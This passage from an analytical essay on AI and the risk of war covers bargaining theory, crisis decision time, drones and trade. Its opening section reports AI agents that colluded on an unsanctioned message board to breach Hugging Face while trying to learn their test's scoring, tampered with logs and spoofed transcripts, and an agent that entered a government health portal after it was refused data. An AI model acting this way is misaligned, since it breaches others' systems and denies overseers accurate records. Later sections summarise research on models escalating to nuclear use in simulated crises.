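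Two intrusions in 2026 raised this difficulty, though neither was an attack by one state on another. When Hugging Face announced the first on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had carried out the whole attack, but not which model had powered the system or whether that model was commercial or one that anybody could download. It reported the case to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether its own data were affected. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found login details that matched some of those stolen from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across an OpenAI address. OpenAI publicly named itself on 21 July. Even then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the two companies described materially different routes of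 attack.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI for an independent inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research. The three spent a total of six days there and published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents running in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a digest of the findings by the company noze. No person had told the agents to attack anyone. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to find out how their test was scored.

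The other intrusion happened first but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had refused it some of the data. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The government's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by writing to a public mailbox for security researchers (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the dates). Australia's cyber intelligence agency learned of it on 15 September and the public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly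 the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

If the target had been a Chinese ministry, its investigators might have traced several hundred cooperating agents to a leading American AI company and would have had good reason to suspect an intelligence operation. The American explanation, that the agents were trying to do well in a test, would have been true. But Beijing would have learned little from it, because Washington could have said the same if it had ordered the attack. In the Medicare case, a victim that found the breach in July would have taken OpenAI's silence for concealment, although OpenAI did not yet know about the breach. The month OpenAI waited after 11 August would have been harder to excuse.

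On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The two companies had no quarrel and could compare their evidence, and OpenAI later let outsiders study its agents' behaviour. In a similar incident between China and the United States, China would have had little reason to trust American investigators, and the United States would have been reluctant to let Chinese investigators examine its most capable model, an example of the transparency–security trade-off. Records can mislead even a trusted investigator. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts examined in the METR inquiry were spoofed, and Greenblatt reported that the agents had tried to tamper with logs.

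Such an incident would not necessarily have led to war. Governments routinely break into one another's networks without fighting over it, and Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, described the effect of the Medicare breach as "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). An intrusion into a military command network during a crisis would be much harder to ignore, because it could be preparation for an attack. Because of the two incidents, a government that attacks deliberately can also now blame a runaway agent with some plausibility.

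Prompt reporting would help innocent parties. In November 2026, Australia decided to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* says this had been left to the companies' discretion. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) points out that the announcement did not define what counts as a model being out of control. A domestic law of this kind also does not warn a foreign rival. A warning could be sent through the incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026, but only once the sender knows what its AI agents have done.

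### Smaller states and armed groups

Most of this argument has concerned two governments that each know who their rival is. As AI spreads, smaller states, rebel movements and companies also become possible attackers, and great powers may support some of them. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether research on AI and war has paid too little attention to non-great-power conflict, which they define to include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. They test the assumption that such conflict poses much less catastrophic risk than conflict between great powers. The alternative they consider is that the two risks are within a factor of ten of each other.

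One of their causal models traces how a smaller war could become a great-power war. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the rate at which great powers join them on opposing sides, the rate at which that involvement creates pressure to escalate, and the share of these cases that nobody defuses. They write the result as the probability of a great-power war given a smaller one, but since the first factor already includes the rate of smaller wars, it makes more sense to read it as the expected number of great-power wars per year. A second model covers indirect effects, such as lost trust or an arms race set off by new weapons. It multiplies the ordinary rate of great-power crises by the share that become wars and by an "instability effect", which is 1 if smaller wars make no difference.

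Kempkey and colleagues judge that, as AI advances, great-power involvement and pressure to escalate are likely to rise, and the ability to defuse a crisis is somewhat likely to decline. Cheap autonomous weapons would let a patron join a war at lower cost and with less exposure, but the weapons might also hit another great power's forces by mistake. Fabricated videos could confuse governments trying to calm a crisis. The paper's most acute current example is the South China Sea, where Chinese pressure on Philippine ships could draw in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines.

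These judgements concern only the direction of each change, but its size is what matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five smaller wars begin each year, that great powers take opposing sides in a fifth of them, that half of those become dangerous, and that governments defuse 98 per cent of the dangerous ones. The model then predicts one great-power war per century. If the success rate falls to 96 per cent, it predicts two, but nobody could measure a difference of two percentage points from the historical record.

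That record contains dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts, and the paper counts none that led to a great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful management of a high risk. They cite 1,152 false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but these are evidence about accidental nuclear war and have little bearing on proxy conflicts. The count of zero is also debatable, because American and Chinese troops fought each other directly in Korea. It holds only if China was not yet a great power.

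Doubt about who is responsible sometimes keeps a war small. The paper points out that Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 without a direct clash with NATO, and that tension with NATO escalated after Russia invaded openly. When a patron can deny its role, its rival can choose not to respond. Better attribution would strengthen deterrence but also make some confrontations harder to avoid.

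The evidence that military technology is spreading is stronger. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and lessons from Iranian drones used in Ukraine have shaped systems later given to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. The paper adds, however, that such groups have so far taken human skill out of war zones, with no sign yet of AI expertise. All its estimates assume that smaller states and armed groups will obtain capable AI, but it does not forecast when. It also counts the spread of AI as both a cause of arms races and a help to terrorists, so adding its pathways together could count the same trend twice.

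Kempkey and colleagues nevertheless call the assumption of a large gap "poorly supported" where smaller wars might lead to great-power war. They do not estimate the risk of great-power conflict, so they cannot say whether the gap is larger or smaller than a factor of ten. An added annual risk of one in 1,000 from smaller wars would be a serious share of the danger if great powers otherwise faced a risk of one in 500, but a minor share if that risk were one in 20.

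## Less time to decide in a crisis, and AI advice in the decision

A government that finds an intruder in its military command network during a crisis may have to decide whether an attack is coming before it can identify the intruder. If striking first gives a large advantage, waiting for an answer is dangerous, and each government knows that its rival is in the same position. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players who understand this predicament could still become its victims. He described a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows because each side worries that the other's fear will lead it to attack.

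### How large a first-strike advantage peace can survive

Suppose that A wins a war with probability f if it attacks first and s if B does. A can always attack first, so it will not accept a share below f − a. B can attack first too, which would be worth 1 − s − b to B, so it will not let A have more than s + b. A settlement therefore exists only if f − a is no larger than s + b, which means that

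f − s ≤ a + b.

The advantage of striking first can be no larger than the two sides' war costs together. Fearon included this case in his 1995 article.

In the first section's example, A won with probability 0.6 whoever attacked, each side lost 0.1 by fighting, and the bargaining range ran from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose instead that attacking first helps a little, so that A's chance of winning is f = 0.65 if A attacks first and s = 0.55 if B does. The range shrinks to 0.55–0.65. Now suppose both sides buy a missile fast enough to destroy the other's aircraft before they take off, and f rises to 0.75 while s falls to 0.45. A wants at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.55, so no settlement is acceptable to both, although neither side has become stronger on average. If they split the prize 0.6 to 0.4, A could expect 0.65 by attacking first, and B could expect 0.45 by doing the same. Each could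 promise to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the promise. If only one side kept it, that side could expect just 0.15 if it were B, or 0.35 if it were A.

The costs in this condition are the attacker's. A surprise attack that destroys much of the victim's means of retaliation lowers those costs, which closes the range from both ends. With the fast missile, a range of 0.55–0.65 would return if attacking cost each side 0.2, and disappear again if a better first strike cut that cost to 0.1. Nuclear retaliation restrains surprise attacks as it does preventive war, but only if the victim's weapons would survive the first strike.

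Fear can start a war even when a settlement exists. Take f = 0.65 and s = 0.55 again, with the prize split 0.6 to 0.4. A expects 0.55 if it attacks. If it waits, it keeps 0.6 unless B attacks, which would leave A with 0.45. A therefore does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of B attacking is above one in three, and the same threshold applies to B. With f = 0.69 and s = 0.51, settlements that give A between 0.59 and 0.61 are still possible, but the threshold at the same split drops to about one in 19. B may not want to fight, but if it suspects that A puts the chance of B attacking at one in ten, it should expect A to attack and so has a reason to attack first.

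### What an extra hour is worth

Time matters because it lets a government check a warning before acting on it. Suppose that A's threshold is one in 19, or about 5 per cent, and that on any day of a crisis the chance that B is about to attack is one in 1,000. A's warning system detects 99 per cent of real preparations and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other days. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is about 9 per cent, which is above A's threshold. If A attacks whenever the alarm sounds, about ten of every eleven of its attacks will be mistakes.

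If A has time to consult a second system that is equally good and fails independently, a second alarm raises the chance of a real attack to about 91 per cent, and no alarm lowers it to 0.1 per cent. A then attacks by mistake on one day in 10,000 instead of one in 100. Real systems share data and software, so their errors often coincide and the gain is smaller. But even an informal check can be enough. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received satellite warnings of a few American missiles and reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

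An intercontinental missile leaves about half an hour for such checks, and one launched from a submarine near the coast leaves much less. In a cyber operation, the attacker may spend months gaining access, but the command that disables a radar or a power grid takes effect within seconds. AI agents can also shorten the preparation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about a week.

Autonomous weapons on each side might also react to the other's before commanders understand what is happening. Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading programs contributed to the fall by responding to one another's sales. Exchanges cancelled some of the trades afterwards, but a government cannot undo a drone attack. It could limit in advance how far its drones may go without a fresh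 order.

Governments also have a reason to delegate. If A lets local commanders or software respond without orders, an attack on its capital no longer paralyses its forces, and s rises. In the fast-missile example, raising s from 0.45 to 0.6 would restore a range of 0.65–0.7. Delegation can also make a threat more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems may have gained credibility because they reduced human control. But software that answers a real attack without orders can also answer a false alarm, with no one in Petrov's position to question the warning.

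### Better sensors and stronger defences

Technology can also give governments more time. Hardened shelters and mobile launchers raise s, because a state that can survive a first strike can wait. AI can speed up the checking, as it did for Hugging Face's investigators.

Sensors are harder to classify. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling wrote that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, reducing one usually increases the other. Even a system that is better in every respect has mixed effects. Suppose that A cuts its false alarms from one day in 100 to one in 1,000, so that an alarm now means a real attack about half the time. If A's government attacks when the chance of a real attack is at least one in 19, it now attacks by mistake a tenth as often as before.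 A calmer government with a threshold of one in three used to ignore alarms, but now has reason to act on them, so it begins to attack by mistake. The same satellites and software might also help A find B's launchers, which would raise f.

Political scientists have long tried to establish whether particular technologies favour attack or defence, but the record suggests that governments seldom know in advance. Before 1914 Europe's general staffs expected rapid offensives to succeed, but machine guns, barbed wire and railways that brought up reserves helped the defenders. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks with tanks that its opponents also had in large numbers, so the outcome depended heavily on how each army used them. A technology that favours attack also doesn't necessarily favour whoever attacks first. Tanks help a counter-attack too, and if the victim of a surprise attack can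 strike back just as effectively, f and s stay close together. We therefore can't conclude from AI's speed alone that AI will close the range, though a mistaken belief that it will could be just as dangerous.

### Language models in simulated crises

If weapons leave little time to deliberate, leaders may turn to software that can read reports and draft options faster than their staff can. In 2023 the US Defense Department was testing five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for military planning. Researchers have since studied what such models recommend in simulated crises.

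In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight imaginary nations interact for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model controlled all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, most of them even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback, which developers use to make models less harmful. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the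 scenario was framed. Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced.

Payne had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it, without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

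Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won none of its four games against other models without a deadline and six of eight with one. Claude's typical peak of escalation was about the same with and without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so the games cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

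All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the simulation randomly escalated it to all-out war. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this feature. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of such an accident, and only the side whose action was escalated knew it was an accident. At 10 per cent, the chance of at least one accident in 20 such actions is 88 per cent, so accidents were very likely in long games. The three wars are therefore weak evidence about what models would choose, although it is reasonable to simulate such accidents.

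The scoring is a more serious problem. After each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually have lost as a result. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes later runs in which models kept taking ways out of the crisis until the experimenters changed the game, and nuclear use followed. The article suggests that a game's objectives drive escalation more than a model's disposition does. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had blamed the training texts, which they think contain far more arguments for coercion than examples of de-escalation. The later runs covered three cases with a few repetitions each, too few to decide between the two explanations.

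Larger experiments with some of the same models support the first explanation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the state that the model advised and repeated every prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models a board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and could win at once by launching them, without facing retaliation. Two of the models that Jensen and colleagues tested also played this game. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 83 to 100 per cent, depending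 on the situation and the language.

A model's disposition still affects whether it launches. In Touchent's English version, when neither side was ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in 30 runs and GPT-5.2 always did. But small changes in wording could outweigh such differences. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to write out its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while the same instruction with "Japanese" in place of "English" produced 37 per cent. An officer who asked an AI adviser for fuller reasoning could change its recommendation without meaning to.

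Jensen and colleagues found that a model's advice could change when it was asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. The share of answers recommending either threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. It averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different doctrines, and a quarter of the responses examined for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Including sentences in the prompt that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8 percentage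 points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models.

In preventive war, time pressure comes from a sense that the chance to act is disappearing. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested whether this pressure makes an AI model more willing to invade. The study used five imagined military interventions and varied seven factors, including the chance of victory and whether the window of opportunity was about to close. It asked GPT-4o mini 64,000 times to rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100, and the average was 35. A closing window added about 1 point, compared with about 26 for high domestic support and 23 for a good chance of victory. Heavy civilian casualties lowered the rating by only about 6 points.

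Chupilkin's claim that the results are remarkably consistent across models is hard to accept. In the one scenario that he gave to four other models, average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A closing window raised Claude's score by 19 points, and a better chance of victory lowered it by 8. Testing only GPT-4o mini would have led to the conclusion that AI advisers ignore closing windows.

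Such experiments can show how a particular model responds to a particular prompt and set of rules, but not what a government would do, because its leaders would read other reports, argue with advisers and fear for their own cities. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so it is unclear whether a rate of 8 or 23 per cent is high. Leaders would use extra time to send private signals, consult allies and request more information, but the study's fixed options left these out. When the researchers repeated a few escalation prompts with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. A military version of a model, with its own instructions and documents, might also behave differently.

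### Whether people follow the advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that a person who formally decides may still come to rely on a machine and carry out its proposals with little thought. They cite research that found such reliance in other settings, and Emery (2021), who found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery suggested that computer models leave out the moral weight that human players feel when making a decision. This evidence is indirect, since it does not show how often officers accept a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected.

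Petrov distrusted his system's warning and was right. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning and a few minutes to think about it, whereas the Patriot crew had to act almost at once. Two cases are too few to show that time made the difference, but an experiment could test this by giving officers correct advice, wrong advice or none and varying how long they had to decide.

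A model can also influence leaders without recommending anything. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that image-recognition software and language models used to analyse a mission can amplify other information that shapes nuclear decisions, even if they seem unrelated to nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise expects AI to matter mostly by changing how people think about escalation and risk. Schelling's problem suggests that a small influence might be enough. If a leader should attack once the chance of an enemy attack passes one in 19, or about 5 per cent, a summary that raises her estimate from 3 to 10 per cent changes the decision. She still makes the decision herself, and she might never learn that the same model would have given a lower figure if asked again.

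## Weaker reasons for governments to keep the peace

A leader whose country would suffer great losses in a war has a strong reason to doubt an alarming report, because attacking by mistake would be ruinous. Most of the thresholds in the earlier examples likewise depend on how much a country would lose by fighting. Technology may reduce those losses, or at least the share borne by the people who decide whether to fight.

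### Cheaper fighting

Suppose that A, in the first section's example, replaces most of its soldiers with drones, so that its loss from fighting falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The bargaining range then shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.7. Two governments that knew all the facts would still settle, but the smaller range leaves less room for other problems. The largest first-strike advantage that peace can survive falls from 0.2 to 0.12. A also gambles on a low offer more readily when it does not know whether B has a hidden capability. Before, it gambled if it put the chance that B had one below 0.6, and now it gambles if it puts that chance below about 0.71.

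If A's drones also raise B's loss to 0.18, B will concede as much as 0.78, and the range shifts in A's favour without narrowing. A may then get what it wants by threatening B. In *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* (Stanford News), Amy Zegart argues that drones make a threat to keep fighting more believable because they let a state sustain operations for longer. She expects such threats to work best against a state without armed drones.

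In a democracy, leaders also have to consider what voters will accept. In a CBS and *New York Times* poll in September 2014, 71 per cent of Americans favoured air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq, and 39 per cent favoured sending ground troops. But people may imagine a different mission when they hear of a different weapon. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, re-examined an experiment by Walsh and Schulzke that tried to isolate the weapon's effect. Americans read one of three mock news stories about a planned attack, which differed only in whether drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops would carry it out. The drone attack won more support than the ground attack, but no more than the attack by piloted aircraft. Using drones instead of ground troops raised support by about as much as a good chance of success did.

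McDonald and Walsh suspected that even this effect was overstated. Leaders may choose drones where ground forces would be in particular danger, so respondents can infer something about the conflict from the choice of weapon. In three new experiments, they told respondents that the weather had determined the choice, and support no longer differed between drones and ground troops. American results may also not hold elsewhere. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that experiments on autonomous weapons have surveyed almost only Americans and have often described "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

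Participants in these experiments are asked about an attack that the government has already planned. Drones may have a larger effect on whether leaders plan an attack at all. American drone strikes in Pakistan rose from at most four a year before 2008 to about 122 in 2010, and it is hard to imagine the United States sending troops across the border that often. The number fell to 48 in 2012, as Pakistanis criticised the civilian deaths and Washington tightened its rules. Pakistan's government had authorised at least some of the strikes, so the campaign is weak evidence about war between states.

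Drones can also keep an incident small. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Governments with drones may therefore use force more often but escalate less often when they lose one.

Wars fought with cheap weapons still kill many people. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* counts 4,957 drone strikes in 2023, up from 421 in 2018. The 2023 strikes killed just over 3,000 people, under 2 per cent of all battle deaths. Deaths from drones rose by only 168 per cent from 2018 to 2023, so the average strike killed about 0.6 people in 2023, compared with 2.7 in 2018. Drones' share of battle deaths is probably higher now, because the rise in drone attacks that the Institute for Economics & Peace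 reports up to 2025 implies about ten times as many strikes as in 2023. In Ukraine both armies use drones in huge numbers, yet the war killed tens of thousands of people in 2025. Losing a drone costs little, but soldiers still have to hold ground within range of the enemy's drones. A government that expects only a fifth of the losses it goes on to suffer will have turned down settlements that it should have accepted.

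### Trade and the fear of losing it

Trade raises the cost of war. In the first section, the prospect of losing 0.1 in trade lowered the least that A would accept from 0.5 to 0.4. However, a state with more to lose is also easier to coerce. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that an enemy may escalate more readily against a state if trade has made fighting more expensive for it, so trade could make war either more or less likely overall.

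Statistical evidence links commerce, broadly defined, to peace. *The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke, 2007) found that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states all predict fewer militarised disputes and wars. In its tests, these factors also account for the peace that other researchers attribute to democracy. However, these correlations don't show what would happen if two rich rivals stopped trading, and some cases don't fit the pattern. Britain and Germany, for example, were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

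Snyder (2016), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, reviews a book by Dale Copeland that tries to explain why trade sometimes fails to keep the peace. Liberal theorists hold that dependence on trade prevents war by giving states more to lose from it. Realists see the same dependence as a vulnerability, which a state may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. According to Snyder's essay, considerable evidence supports both views. Copeland argues that trade restrains a government that expects it to continue, but that a government that expects to be cut off may fight while it still can. Japan, for example, bought most of its oil from the United States until the US government stopped the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked that December.

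In the example, if A is sure that B will end their trade anyway, A no longer loses that trade by fighting, and the least it will accept returns from 0.4 to 0.5. If losing the trade would weaken A's forces, A also has a motive for preventive war. Gartzke found Copeland's evidence impressive but thought that ambiguities in the theory and method made the conclusions less clear. Monteiro and Debs object that studies of this kind do not trace expectations back to anything objective. Without such a link, a historian can too easily infer from a government's going to war that it was pessimistic.

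One reason for pessimism is that governments have used trade against one another. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, which gives lasting power to the states that control them. These states can watch what passes through a hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut adversaries off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies can do both with the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could watch what passed through the internet but could not cut other states off, because it lacked the domestic institutions to demand this. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. Each use of this power gives other governments a reason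 to expect further uses and to reduce their exposure.

For AI, the most important dependence is on chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022, and both countries are paying to produce more at home. Automated factories could also let rich countries make goods that they now import because foreign labour is cheap. If these changes cut what A would lose in trade from 0.1 to 0.02, A would refuse any share below 0.48, whereas before it would have accepted 0.4. Similarly, a war over Taiwan would do less harm to the United States or China if that country could do without the island's factories.

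The same independence would remove the fear of an embargo, which according to Copeland is what makes trade dangerous. It would also make Taiwan's factories a weaker reason to fight over the island. The most dangerous time may be the transition, when one state is nearly self-sufficient and could, without much harm to itself, cut off a rival that still depends on trade. A complete break would be difficult because a country would have to replace much more than Taiwan's factories. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

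### Governments that need their citizens less

Public opinion about casualties restrains only leaders who depend on the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state through the gradual adoption of AI, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. Governments have needed citizens to earn taxable wages, staff offices and fight. Even people who could not vote therefore had some leverage, because they could strike, evade taxes or desert. Companies and ministries face competition, so each has a reason to replace people with AI once it is cheaper. As they do, citizens lose leverage even if elections continue.

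Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned that humanity as a whole could lose control of its institutions. Applying this concern to war between states requires assuming that citizens used their leverage to keep the peace.

The first step, that AI will go on replacing people, is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If automation stalled while people still did a fifth of the essential jobs, a strike by those workers might be more powerful than strikes are now.

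Some historical evidence suggests that taxpayers restrain war. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament from 1629 to 1640. He could not easily pay for wars without its taxes, and he made peace with France and Spain. In 1640 he asked Parliament for money to fight the Scots, and when it refused he fought anyway and lost. Governments funded by oil give some idea of how states act when they don't need taxpayers. Iraq invaded two of its neighbours. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' money. But Norwegians still do most of Norway's work, and they might have less influence if machines did it.

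Soldiers have sometimes ended a war by refusing to fight. Desertion and mutiny did much to take Russia out of the First World War, though only after nearly three years. The United States ended conscription in 1973, partly because of protests against the Vietnam War, and later fought in Afghanistan for 20 years with volunteers. This fits the argument that governments can fight longer when they don't rely on conscripts. But about 2,500 American service members died in Afghanistan, compared with about 58,000 in Vietnam, and the lower death toll may explain the public's patience better than the end of the draft does.

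The last step is the weakest. Citizens sometimes want war, as many Americans did against Spain in 1898, and a ruler who does not need the public has less to gain from a popular war. In the first section, A's ruler refused every settlement because he expected a war to secure his hold on office. He loses this motive if his citizens cannot remove him. Suppose instead that both rulers gain nothing personally from war but ignore their citizens' losses, so that a and b are zero. The bargaining range then shrinks to the single point 0.6. Indifference alone does not cause a war, but any first-strike advantage or disagreement about the odds would now cause one.

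### How much the future counts

A government that breaks an agreement also gives up the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose two states have agreed to limit their AI programmes and decide each year whether to comply. In any year, each gets R = 3 if both comply and P = 1 if both cheat. A state that cheats while the other complies gets T = 5. After a breach neither trusts the other again, and both get 1 from then on. With δ again as the value placed on next year's payoff relative to this year's, compliance is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds if

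δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, compliance is worth 30 and cheating only 14, so the agreement is safe by a wide margin.

Now suppose that cheating wins, with probability q, a permanent lead worth 5 in every later year, and otherwise leads to mutual cheating as before. Cheating is then worth 5 + δ(1 + 4q)/(1 − δ), and cooperation holds only if

δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, cooperation fails once q passes about 0.44. If q is above 0.5, cooperation would require δ to be larger than 1, so no amount of patience is enough. Patience normally protects an agreement because the punishment for cheating comes later, and patient governments give more weight to the future. Here the prize for cheating also comes later, so they give more weight to that as well.

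The payoffs are invented for illustration, and nobody knows q for a real AI programme, but the example shows how much the value of cheating depends on how long a lead would last. If the rival caught up after five years and the payoff fell back to 1, cheating would be worth about 28.7 at δ = 0.9 even if it were certain to win the lead, less than the 30 from compliance. On the same assumptions, a six-year lead would make cheating worth more than compliance. Fearon's doubts about a permanent advantage in AI are therefore also a reason to think an agreement could survive.

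### Growth, compensation and shared danger

Technology could also give governments stronger reasons to keep the peace. As countries grow richer, they rely less on land, minerals and unskilled labour and more on skills and capital, which are harder for a conqueror to exploit. Occupying a foreign country also takes many soldiers, who have become more expensive to employ. Rich states therefore compete less over resources, though they still fight over one another's policies and governments.

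AI could make conquest either less profitable or more profitable. It might reduce the gains further because a spy can copy a model without an army, and defenders can wreck a data centre before invaders arrive. But conquest became less profitable partly because labour was expensive. If machines made labour and expertise cheap, the scarce resources would be land, minerals and energy, which armies can seize. Automated surveillance could also lower the cost of an occupation. Gartzke's finding comes from economies that ran on human work, so it may be a poor guide to economies that rely on machines.

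Growth that a war would interrupt also lets governments offer each other more. Suppose AI adds 0.3 to the prize, but only in peacetime. War is still worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, but they now have 1.3 to divide, so their joint gain from settling rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Growth that raises every payoff in proportion has no such effect, and multiplying all the payoffs in the repeated game by ten leaves the limit on q at 0.44. The limit would be higher, about 0.65, for a government that valued each doubling of its payoff equally, because it would care more about going from 1 to 3 than from 3 to 5.

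Some disputes are over things that economic growth does not make more plentiful. Two rich states may still want the same island, and neither can gain relative power unless the other loses it. A promise of later compensation also faces the commitment problem, which any scheme for sharing AI's gains would have to solve.

Fear of a common danger has sometimes, but not always, led rivals to cooperate. In 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They also worked together to eradicate smallpox, and the Soviet Union donated large amounts of vaccine. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination on AI because of another common danger, that people in every country could lose influence over their institutions. But during the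 COVID-19 pandemic, which threatened both countries, relations between the United States and China grew worse as officials on each side blamed the other country for the outbreak.

Smallpox vaccine gave neither superpower a lead over the other, whereas the AI systems that might endanger everyone are also the ones that might give one government a lead. How far the danger restrains a government depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. Suppose the winner of the lead in the repeated game might lose control of its AI and get nothing from then on. If a government puts that chance at 50 per cent, the lead is worth 2.5 a year on average, and at δ = 0.9 it does better to cooperate than to cheat, even if cheating is certain to win the lead. If it puts the chance at 5 per cent, the limit on q rises only from 0.44 to 0.47.

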